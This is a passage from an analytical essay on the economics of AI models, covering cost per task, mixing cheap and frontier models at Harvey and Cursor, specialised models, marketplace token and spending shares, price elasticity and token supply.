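| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
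| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run. Opus 4.8 has a lower token price than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost 9% more to run. Grok 4.5 cost 10% less to run than GLM-5.2, despite its higher token price.

The number of tokens also depends on the software around the model. An agent may call a model ten or twenty times to finish one task, and often sends it the same background material each time. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Writer kept the same six models and replaced only the software around them. The cost per task fell by 41% and quality held up. A business can therefore spend much less on frontier models without moving any work to cheaper ones.

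The suite's cost doesn't include checking the answers or dealing with the wrong ones, which in professional work can cost far more than the model. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, created a benchmark of tasks that a partner might give a junior lawyer, such as reviewing the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives results for a version with 120 private tasks. Three AI models judge each draft, which passes only if it meets every criterion and contains no serious fabrication.

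The last column below adds $300 for a lawyer to review each draft. That figure is invented, and the calculation assigns no value to failed drafts.

| Model (maximum effort) | Drafts that pass | Model cost per draft | Model cost per passing draft | Total cost per passing draft, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | $1.92 | $17 | $2,720 |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | $7.33 | $35 | $1,478 |
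| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | $6.35 | $42 | $2,042 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | $39.84 | $553 | $4,720 |

GPT-6.2 Sol looks like the best buy if the cost of reviewing drafts is left out. With review included, the firm should choose the model whose drafts pass most often, and even doubling that model's price would barely change the total cost. The difference between models is smaller in practice, because a lawyer would repair a draft that was nearly right, and all four models met more than 90% of the individual criteria.

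The most expensive model isn't always the most reliable. For example, Fable 5.2 at medium effort cost $9.67 a draft and passed 6.4% of the time. A customer could therefore cut its bill by three-quarters by changing the effort setting, which would reduce Anthropic's revenue even if the customer stayed.

Small differences in ability matter more when every part of a task has to be right. In July, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria on an earlier version of Harvey's benchmark and GLM-5.2 met 91.0%. A typical task has about 50 criteria, so if mistakes were spread randomly, Fable 5 would meet all 50 on 3.7% of tasks and GLM-5.2 on 0.9%. Mistakes actually cluster on certain tasks, and Fable 5 passed 14.2% of tasks, but the calculation shows how a gap of less than three percentage points can become a fourfold difference in tasks completed without a mistake.

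### Harvey and Cursor

One widely repeated example of mixing models comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 24 July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), which relays the report, Harvey uses GLM-5.2 for routine tasks and gives it a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If the task is too hard, GLM-5.2 calls Fable 5. The 凤凰网 article gives no figures for cost or quality.

However, Fireworks, a company that trains and hosts open models, has published results from a test with Harvey that used slightly older models. GLM-5.1 did most of the work on 100 legal tasks and could query Claude Opus 4.7 for advice.

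| Set-up | Tasks fully passed | Model cost for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |
| GLM-5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM-5.1 with advice from Opus 4.7 | 18 | $368 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 11 | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6 with extra legal training | 15 | $84 |

GLM-5.1 called its advisor model less than once per task on average, usually when checking its work. The combination cost 61% less than Opus alone, a saving much too large to be due to chance. Its lead of four tasks could be luck, and Fireworks has an interest in the result because it sells this service.

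This is a large loss of revenue for Anthropic. Adding Opus raised the cost by about $250, some of which paid for extra work by GLM-5.1, so Anthropic received at most about a quarter of the $954 it would have earned if Opus had done everything.

This arrangement works only if the cheap model can detect when it needs help. Composio's *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* describes a search for 130 files that contained a security flaw. Fable 5 found all 130, while GLM-5.2 found 120 and reported that the list was complete. This was a single task, and Composio sells tools for AI agents, but it shows that a cheap model can miss part of a job without detecting any need to call a stronger one.

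The Journal's other example was a test by the coding company Cursor. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that groups of AI agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to its source code or the internet. This cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5, or $1,339 with Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, Composer. 凤凰网 reports the same costs but mistakenly says Cursor built a web browser, which Lin describes as an earlier project.

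Cursor divided the agents into planners, which broke the project into pieces, and workers, which wrote the code. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the cost of each combination.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
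| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Lin reports that GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and the two mixed teams all eventually passed every test in a suite that the agents didn't know about. He graded the runs that used Opus or Fable alone only informally. He concludes that a large project needs frontier intelligence at only a few points, mainly for the first division of the work and the important design decisions. Once a planner has made these decisions, a cheaper model can follow its instructions.

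The headline comparison exaggerates the savings from using cheap worker models. GPT-5.5 used 14.7 billion tokens at about 72 cents per million, while Opus and Composer together used 2.6 billion at about 52 cents per million, so most of the difference in cost came from the number of tokens. A fairer comparison is with Opus alone, which cost almost four times as much as Opus with Composer, but even that assumes Opus alone would have produced equally good work.

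Cursor sells Composer, and its owner, SpaceX, makes Grok, so the two cheapest results both favour the company's own products. SQLite is also unusually well suited to cheap worker models. It has an 835-page manual describing exactly what it should do, and most companies that want new software can't supply one. Its behaviour is easy to test, and its source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training.

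The frontier model was still valuable as the planner: Opus produced a small share of the tokens but accounted for about $928 of the $1,339 total. That $928 is 82% less than Anthropic would have earned if Opus had done the whole project. Using Fable 5, a better planner, didn't lower the total. It used fewer tokens for planning than Opus did, but its workers used several times as many.

### Specialised models

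In both examples, the cheaper model could also have been given extra training for its job. In a 2025 position paper, Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued that AI agents should use small models for most tasks and call a large model only when they need broader abilities. Agents repeat a few narrow operations, such as choosing a tool or putting data into a fixed format, and a small model trained for these can be reliable as well as cheap.

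Harvey's results support part of this argument. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a version of GLM-5.2 trained to extract information from up to 10,000 documents at a time. This version gave better answers and citations than the strongest models Harvey compared it with, at about a tenth of the cost. GLM-5.2 itself is far from the frontier in general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists its score as 34 on a later version of the company's index, against 53 for Fable 5.1. But a customer who needs only one skill doesn't need extra training to close that general gap.

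A specialised model can also learn from data that no general model was trained on. Harvey and the company Engram trained a small Qwen model on a simulated law firm's records, so that it no longer had to search all of them for every question. This cut the cost per query by 90%, and the model completed tasks about as well as leading frontier models.

Harvey's most ambitious model, Tenet, shows what specialisation costs. Harvey and Fireworks trained Kimi K3 on legal tasks for two months, using about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour per chip, the chips would have cost about $1.1 million, not counting staff or the experts who wrote training data. If Tenet saved $5 a task, Harvey would need to run about 216,000 tasks to recover that money. A supplier to many law firms might do that quickly, but few individual firms could.

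Tenet completed almost twice as many of Harvey's unseen test tasks as the original Kimi K3. It also did better on legal benchmarks from other companies, though training was only part of the reason. On one of these, running the original K3 with Harvey's software raised its score from 58.8% to 67.5%.

The argument against specialised models is that general ones keep taking over their work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins, a job that biologists usually give to specialised models. But specialised models still did part of the work, including helping to choose which designs to test. In law, the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Astra for Law on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A company that spends two months training a specialised model may have to train again to stay ahead if the next general model does the job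 just as well.

OpenAI's Astra for Law is, judging by its name, a legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, specialisation doesn't necessarily take revenue from frontier developers, because they can sell specialised models themselves and have the best general models to start from.

Most of the independent specialists discussed here are adapted general models. Harvey used Kimi, GLM and Qwen, and Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi model as Composer 2. Adapting a model can still involve a lot of new training. The Decoder reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute budget went to Cursor's additional training.

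These companies therefore depend on someone else to publish a good general model. If new open-weight releases slowed, the companies could keep training existing models. Fireworks improved Kimi K2.6 by training it on its own successful attempts, which requires no access to a frontier model. But the base models' general abilities would become outdated, and a specialized model relies on those abilities whenever a task goes beyond its training.

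Cursor is trying to stop depending on Moonshot's weights. It says it is working with SpaceX to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much compute. Cursor would then have to pay for its own pretraining, as frontier developers do.

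## How much business use has moved to cheaper models

Harvey and Cursor both build AI products, so their mix of models is weak evidence of what other businesses use. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter provide broader figures. Taboga estimates OpenRouter's weekly use at three dates. In his figures, the leading closed models are all those from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI except their open-weight ones.

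| Week beginning | All tokens | Leading closed models | Everything else | Leading closed models' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.19 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 2.88 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 44.81 trillion | 23% |

During 2025, use of the leading closed models grew about as fast as use of other models, so their share hardly changed. Over the next six months, their use almost tripled, but total use grew almost eightfold, so their share fell. Most of the other use was of open models, though some was of closed models from other companies. According to a Citi note cited in Khaleej Times' *Cheaper AI is better* (2026), open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 34% in January to 65% in June.

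In *State of AI* (December 2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues thought that open models had settled at roughly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, and both companies gain when customers use many models. Within about six months, open models' share had doubled.

### Why tokens and money tell different stories

On Vercel, which runs a similar service, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Open models' share of that traffic reached a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

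Anthropic received 65% of spending in July with 30% of tokens because its tokens cost more. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), its average token that month cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other developers. If Anthropic sells 30 tokens at $4.40 each and the others sell 70 at $1 each, Anthropic collects $132 of the $202 total, or 65%.

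Open-weight models accounted for 36% of Vercel's tokens in July but only 8.6% of the spending. Their share of spending had been less than 4% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Nearly all of the increase in spending went to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel thinks these two are the first open-weight models to do a meaningful amount of the work that closed models used to do.

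The four largest frontier developers' share of spending on the platform fell from 95% in June to 89% in July. But total spending rose 37%, so spending on their models still rose about 28%.

A frontier developer can keep a high share of spending and still lose a lot of revenue, because businesses spend little on the work they move to a cheap model. Suppose two companies each spend $100 a month on a frontier model. One moves half its work to a model that costs a tenth as much. The other keeps all its existing work on the frontier model and gives the cheap model the same amount of new work.

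| | Company that moves half its work | Company that adds new work |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the frontier model | $50 | $100 |
| Spending on the cheap model | $5 | $10 |
| Cheap model's share of tokens | 50% | 50% |
| Frontier model's share of spending | 91% | 91% |

Both companies have the same shares, but the frontier developer has lost half its revenue from one and none from the other. To tell them apart, we need to know how many dollars each company spends on the frontier model.

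Vercel's dollar figures are estimates, because it values every request at the developer's list price. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, from Ramp, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer discounts to customers who sign contracts, so Vercel may overstate what they earn. Vercel may also understate the use of open models, because its July shares count only four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel also has an interest in the results, because its service is more useful to businesses that use several models.

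### Customers who paid more for less

A year earlier, OpenRouter's customers strongly preferred closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which Taboga cites as evidence of switching costs, estimates that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Yet open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science.

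Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about 6.4 times as much as open ones on average over the study period, with open models costing 15.66% as much as closed ones. They separately calculated average prices for summer 2025, which were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, a ratio of about eight. Taboga quotes these summer prices but says that closed models cost about six times as much, which matches the average over the study period.

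Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on tests of science and programming and cost 18 cents per million tokens against GPT-4.1's $2. Nagle and Yue calculate that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if customers had switched to an open model whenever one scored higher and cost less than the closed model they were using.

They estimate that the same changes across the whole market would have saved customers about $25 billion in 2025. For the size of the market, they rely on a Menlo Ventures survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Menlo, a venture capital firm, is an investor in OpenRouter, and Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

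The $25 billion figure leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle also says in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that some companies avoid open models because they wrongly believe that using one makes their data public.

If Citi's figure for June 2026 is right, closed models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had by then fallen to about 35%.

### What American businesses pay for

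Ramp has found a much smaller shift to open models. It tracks card and invoice payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). Ramp sells software for controlling spending, including on tokens, so it benefits when businesses worry about their AI bills. It also offers routing, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

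To estimate the use of open models, Ramp counts the businesses that pay for platforms offering access to many models. In January 2026, 4.5% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for one of these platforms, and by August Ramp put the figure at 6.4%. The platforms also sell access to closed models, so Ramp thinks the share using open models is lower. But this method would miss businesses that run open models on their own servers or through their usual cloud provider.

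According to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the businesses using these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that buy AI. Their median spending had risen 21% in a month, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp concludes that open models do not appear to be replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The share still paying those companies is weaker evidence for this than the rise in spending, because a business that had moved nine-tenths of its work from Claude to DeepSeek would still count as an Anthropic customer. But the rise in spending does not show how much of the money went to frontier developers.

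Ramp finds more movement to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own cheaper models. Its economist told Roytburg that some companies now make a mid-priced model, such as GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet, the default for employees. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

That was still higher than at the start of July. GPT-5.6 Sol came out that month, and Claude Fable 5 returned after a three-week suspension, so some of the fall may have been early interest in new models wearing off. In October, frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, according to Ramp. This suggests that customers were no longer switching to cheaper models as quickly, but it doesn't show that frontier models had recovered all the lost use, because their share of spending is normally higher than their share of tokens.

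Many businesses were not ready to pay for the most capable model. Ramp found that in the month after Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there. These figures come from users of Ramp's token-management software, who are more technical than its other customers, so Ramp expects that the typical business used Fable even less.

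### Over budget

Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after employees rushed to use AI coding tools. Its technology chief confirmed that the budget was gone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). Uber responded by capping use, which limits what frontier developers earn from the company but doesn't necessarily shift any of its business to cheaper models.

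According to Taboga, Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, so Anthropic lost the whole account. Coinbase also saved money, but only part of the saving came from moving work to cheaper models.

Other large companies started to control their spending. In May, Amazon and Meta shut down internal leaderboards that ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Microsoft cancelled Claude Code subscriptions, according to Roytburg. Microsoft develops its own models, so it may have had reasons besides cost.

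Some businesses have spent more on AI than they planned. Harold Byun, who runs BlueRock, a startup that helps companies use AI systems safely, told Khaleej Times that customers reported going 20% to 30% over budget as soon as their licences changed. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The client is anonymous, and one mistake of that size is weak evidence of normal spending.

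AI spending is harder to justify when the benefits are small. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. Such a company can cut back on its use of AI instead of looking for a cheaper model.

### How typical marketplace customers are

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market they studied. OpenRouter has grown since but is still small. Sacra estimates its annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026, and it charges a fee of about 5%. If all its revenue came from that fee, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter, less than 3% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August.

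OpenRouter's customers also differ from large American companies. More than half of its use in 2025 came from outside the United States, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that creative roleplay was one of the most popular uses of open models on the platform. A large company with strict security rules is more likely to contract directly with a developer or cloud provider.

Vercel's traffic is closer to business use because it comes from applications that companies have released. But only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June, so the open models' large share of tokens came from that minority and from smaller companies and consumer applications.

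Vercel's customers also adopt new models unusually quickly. In July, 81% of their tokens went to models that had not been available on the platform six months earlier. By contrast, Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that the model Datadog saw most often in the AI systems it monitors in March 2026 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years before. A business that leaves a working system alone for that long is moving neither to open models nor to the latest frontier model.

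Marketplace figures probably overstate how much work large, cautious companies have moved, but they may be a better guide to the customers who spend the most with frontier developers. Among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which have the engineers to set up routing and test cheaper models.

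These heavy spenders cut back by nearly 10% per employee in August. By October, they were spending a median of $10,200 per employee each month, more than before the cut. Ramp's figures leave out companies that don't use its services, which probably include many of the world's largest. Anthropic told investors that it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). If a few hundred of them moved their work to cheaper models, it could affect Anthropic's revenue more than thousands of small businesses doing the same.

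### Work taken from frontier models, and new work

Most of the growth in cheaper models on OpenRouter cannot have come from work that the leading closed models were doing there in January 2026. Those models were then processing 4.61 trillion tokens a week. Even if customers had moved all of it to other models, that would explain only about 11% of the 42 trillion weekly tokens the other models gained by July.

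This calculation assumes that a cheaper model needs the same number of tokens for the same work. If it needed twice as many, the figure would be 22%. Some of the other growth may be work that customers moved from outside OpenRouter. If a company switched from buying Claude directly from Anthropic to using DeepSeek through OpenRouter, its usage would look like new traffic, even though Anthropic had lost a customer.

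Google's losses on Vercel are clearer evidence that work moved from one provider to another. Its share of tokens fell from 24% in June to 10.7% in July. Total traffic rose 59%, so Google's traffic must have fallen by about 29%. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, largely in consumer applications such as personal assistants. Some of that work may already have been running on Google's cheaper models, in which case frontier models did not lose it.

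Vercel describes demand for Kimi K3 as new because customers kept using Moonshot's older models almost as much as before. That shows that customers moved little work to K3 from those models, but they could still have moved work to it from Claude or GPT.

Customers move work to more expensive models as well as to cheaper ones. In July, about a quarter of Vercel's larger users cut their average price per token by more than 30%, while another quarter of them paid at least 20% more per token. Those paying more had usually been using cheap models, and may have found that some tasks needed better ones.

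The average price across Vercel fell 13.6% that month, and would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. But the mix can change without anyone moving existing work, because a single new application that makes millions of simple requests can lower the average. OpenAI's average price per token fell 42%, mainly because 85% of its additional traffic went to its cheapest GPT-5 model.

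Some of this new work is in customer service. Support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Ramp expects many of these uses to suit faster, cheaper models. If a company builds its first support chatbot on one, Anthropic loses no existing revenue but misses a sale it might have made. In the revenue formula, this reduces n, the new spending that frontier developers receive, without increasing m, the share of existing revenue that moves away.

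The leading closed models could have missed out on a large amount of sales. If they had kept their January share of OpenRouter's tokens, they would have handled about 36 trillion a week in July instead of 13 trillion. But customers sent many of those 23 trillion tokens to cheaper models because the price was so low, and might not have bought the tokens at frontier prices.

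## Whether lower prices raise or reduce spending on AI

Cheaper tokens attract work that nobody would pay frontier prices for, but total spending may rise or fall. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above 1. For example, if a 1% price cut leads customers to buy 2% more tokens, they spend more in total, but if they buy only 0.5% more, they spend less.

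For large cuts the effect compounds. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, then

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)

Here is what a 90% price cut does at three elasticities.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

People in the AI industry call the last case the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Strictly, the paradox concerns how much of a resource people use, not how much they spend. If a new method halves the computing needed for each token, the industry needs more chips only if customers more than double the number of tokens they use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging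 Market for Intelligence*, point out that spending and resource use move together when price equals cost. When a developer instead cuts its price by accepting a smaller profit, any extra use requires more chips, even if the developer's revenue falls.

Chip suppliers can also maintain their income at an elasticity below 1. In the earlier example of a customer who replaced Claude with a hosted open model at a fifth of the price, compute suppliers needed about 3.7 times as much work to recover their income. An elasticity of 0.82 would produce that increase, and the customer's AI bill would be a quarter lower than before. Suppliers would recover their income despite the lower bill because the hosting company spends a larger share of its revenue on compute than Anthropic does. The view that cheaper models only shift revenue can therefore be right about chip makers even if total spending on models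 falls.

### What the estimates compare

The lowest estimate comes from Aubakirova and colleagues, who compared the price and use of models sold on OpenRouter's marketplace. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If use responded to price cuts at that rate, making AI 90% cheaper would raise use by about 15% and cut spending by nearly 90%.

But the comparison is between different models, and better models tend to cost more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, and customers used it roughly 9,000 times as much, presumably because it was better. These differences in quality hide much of the effect of price, and Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim to have tested cause and effect.

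Even an accurate figure for each model would not describe the whole market, because a customer who switches to a cheaper model increases that model's use but not total use. A snapshot of prices and use also misses delayed effects, since a company may take a year to build a product that depends on a price cut.

Demirer and colleagues control for model quality by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. Some of these models have more than 20 hosts. The estimated elasticity is 0.55 without accounting for which model each company hosts, 1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model, and 1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts. The last estimate has an error range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

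The market as a whole must respond less to price than this, because switching between hosts of the same model is about the easiest change a customer can make, and OpenRouter's software often does it automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore think a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They leave open whether one could appear over several years, as companies find new uses for AI.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, sorts each developer's models into flagship, mid-range and cheap groups and follows them from August 2025 to February 2026. Lisk estimates an elasticity of 0.78 for a group. However, Lisk had to assume how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller amount raises the estimate to 1.10. The prices of individual models also barely changed during those months, so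 most of the price changes in the data came from customers choosing different models within a group or from new models joining it.

Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026, so it needed 25% more use to earn the same revenue from the model. As a rough estimate based on the two elasticities above, that revenue would have fallen by about 5% at 0.78 and risen by about 2% at 1.10.

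### When a rival cuts its price

Substitution depends instead on how much use of a frontier model falls when a rival's model gets cheaper. Claude's customers might respond strongly to changes in its price and still ignore changes in DeepSeek's.

On OpenRouter, buyers of closed models largely ignored the prices of open ones until early 2026. Lisk estimates that when one closed product raises its price by 10%, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3%, while use of an open product rises by less than 0.1%. The effect is equally weak in reverse. If one open product halved its price, a typical closed product would lose about 0.6% of its use, and if ten open products did so, it would lose only about 6%.

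Launches of new models support the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with little effect on OpenAI or Google. Use of Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app, grew fast without visibly reducing the use of other leading models.

This evidence is reassuring for frontier developers, but it is old. Lisk's data end in February 2026, and open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens roughly doubled in the first half of that year. Customers' response to price changes is also only part of the threat. Kimi K3 could take work from Claude without any price changing, because no model that good had been available at that price before. Aubakirova and colleagues expected customers to become more sensitive to price as models became more alike.

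### The August discounts

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers a promotion that came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, customers could buy two of OpenAI's new models, Terra and Luna, at half price. OpenAI cut its list prices three days into the promotion, which made the total discount larger. The flagship, Sol, had come out on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price. The last column below is the change in use multiplied by the change in price.

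| Model | Price cut for most of the period | Daily tokens | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times as much |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times as much |

If price explains all of the increase, the elasticity was about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. But in the six days after the promotion ended and both prices doubled, average use was 38% higher than during the promotion. Customers were evidently still adopting the new models, so adoption must also explain some of the earlier growth. The discount may have caused part of that adoption by persuading people to try the models, in which case OpenAI continued to benefit after prices rose. About a third of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the promotion were still using them afterwards.

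Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of this gain came out of other developers' shares. Most of those developers still handled more tokens than before, but use of Anthropic's models fell. The discounts therefore probably created a lot of new work and may have taken some existing work from Anthropic, though the figures cannot show where Anthropic's customers went.

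### Which prices have fallen

OpenAI's fivefold price cut on 30 July applied only to Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), Luna's price fell to 20 cents per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Terra's price fell by 20%. OpenAI made Sol available in a faster version but did not announce a lower price for it.

OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency, and Axios also mentions pressure from Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI says one set of software improvements lowered the cost of serving a model by 20%. It would need far larger savings than that to cut a price by 80% without making less profit on each token.

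Anthropic's September price cut applied to Opus, which is below Fable in the company's range. The cut was smaller than the 67% reduction that YipitData reported for Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

Morningstar's 97% fall is in the price of a fixed level of performance, not the price of any particular model. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, Luna at its highest setting got the same score as GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about one-thirteenth of the price per token. Customers get that saving only if they switch to the newer, smaller model. Those who stay with GPT-5.4, or always buy the best model available, don't get a price cut close to 97%.

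Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but finds no steady decline for flagships. This is partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million tokens read, so a model leaves the category when its price falls to $5 or less.

Still, the highest prices have gone up. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens written, twice as much as Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. According to Willison, Google also scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026. At the low end of the market, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written.

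Frontier developers are therefore competing on price at the lower end of their range while charging more at the top. That makes sense if price will drive away customers with simple work but not those with difficult work. This pricing also means that p, the price cut on work that stays, is much smaller for the newest models than the headlines suggest.

### Why bills rose anyway

For most of 2025, customers spent what they saved on better models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of GPT-4-level ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. In 2026 customers traded up less, and the average price that Ramp tracks fell sharply. Ramp's economist told Fortune (2026) that the average prices customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI had jumped when Fable 5 and Sol came out, then fell back because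 mid-priced models "are also really good".

Many companies' bills still rose because each task used more tokens. Say a model answers a programmer's question using 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents. A year later, the programmer gives the whole job to an agent, which uses 100,000 tokens at $2 per million. That costs 20 cents, ten times as much, even though the price per token has fallen by 80%.

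Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 700 million each, and that Apple let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. At that limit, an engineer would spend $75,000 over 250 working days.

Rising bills don't prove that the price elasticity of demand is above 1, even though they look like the Jevons paradox. Companies adopted agents largely because models became able to do long tasks, and many would have bought agents at the old price. Some of the extra tokens were wasted, as Writer's experiment with agent software showed.

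Some companies, such as Uber, cap their AI spending. A company with a fixed AI budget spends the same amount whatever the price, so its elasticity is exactly 1. A price cut lets it buy more work but brings developers no more money. Frontier developers can earn more from these customers only if the customers raise their budgets or spend a larger share of them on frontier models. Ramp's figures for October 2026, when prices fell but spending hardly moved, imply an elasticity of about 1.07 if only price changed.

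### Token demand and the supply of chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. At those rates, if demand started at half of capacity, it would catch up in about eight months.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The result depends heavily on how much text the model has to process first.

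| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

These chips could have handled all of the world's requests at the time if most were short or of medium length, but heavy use of long agent sessions could exceed their capacity. Epoch AI calculates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, those engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could produce with the longest requests.

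The estimates of supply and demand are both rough. The supply estimate counts only chips that make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, which understates supply, but it also assumes that none of them are busy with training or research, which overstates it. The tenfold growth in demand is based on the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers, and these totals mix small models with large ones.

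Falling prices also account for some of the tenfold growth in tokens. If the average price halved over the year and the elasticity was 1, the price cut alone would have doubled use. Demand at a constant price would then have grown fivefold, still faster than supply. If the price fell by three-quarters, demand at a constant price would have grown only 2.5-fold, and supply would be catching up. The growth in tokens is therefore compatible with either a worsening shortage or an easing one.

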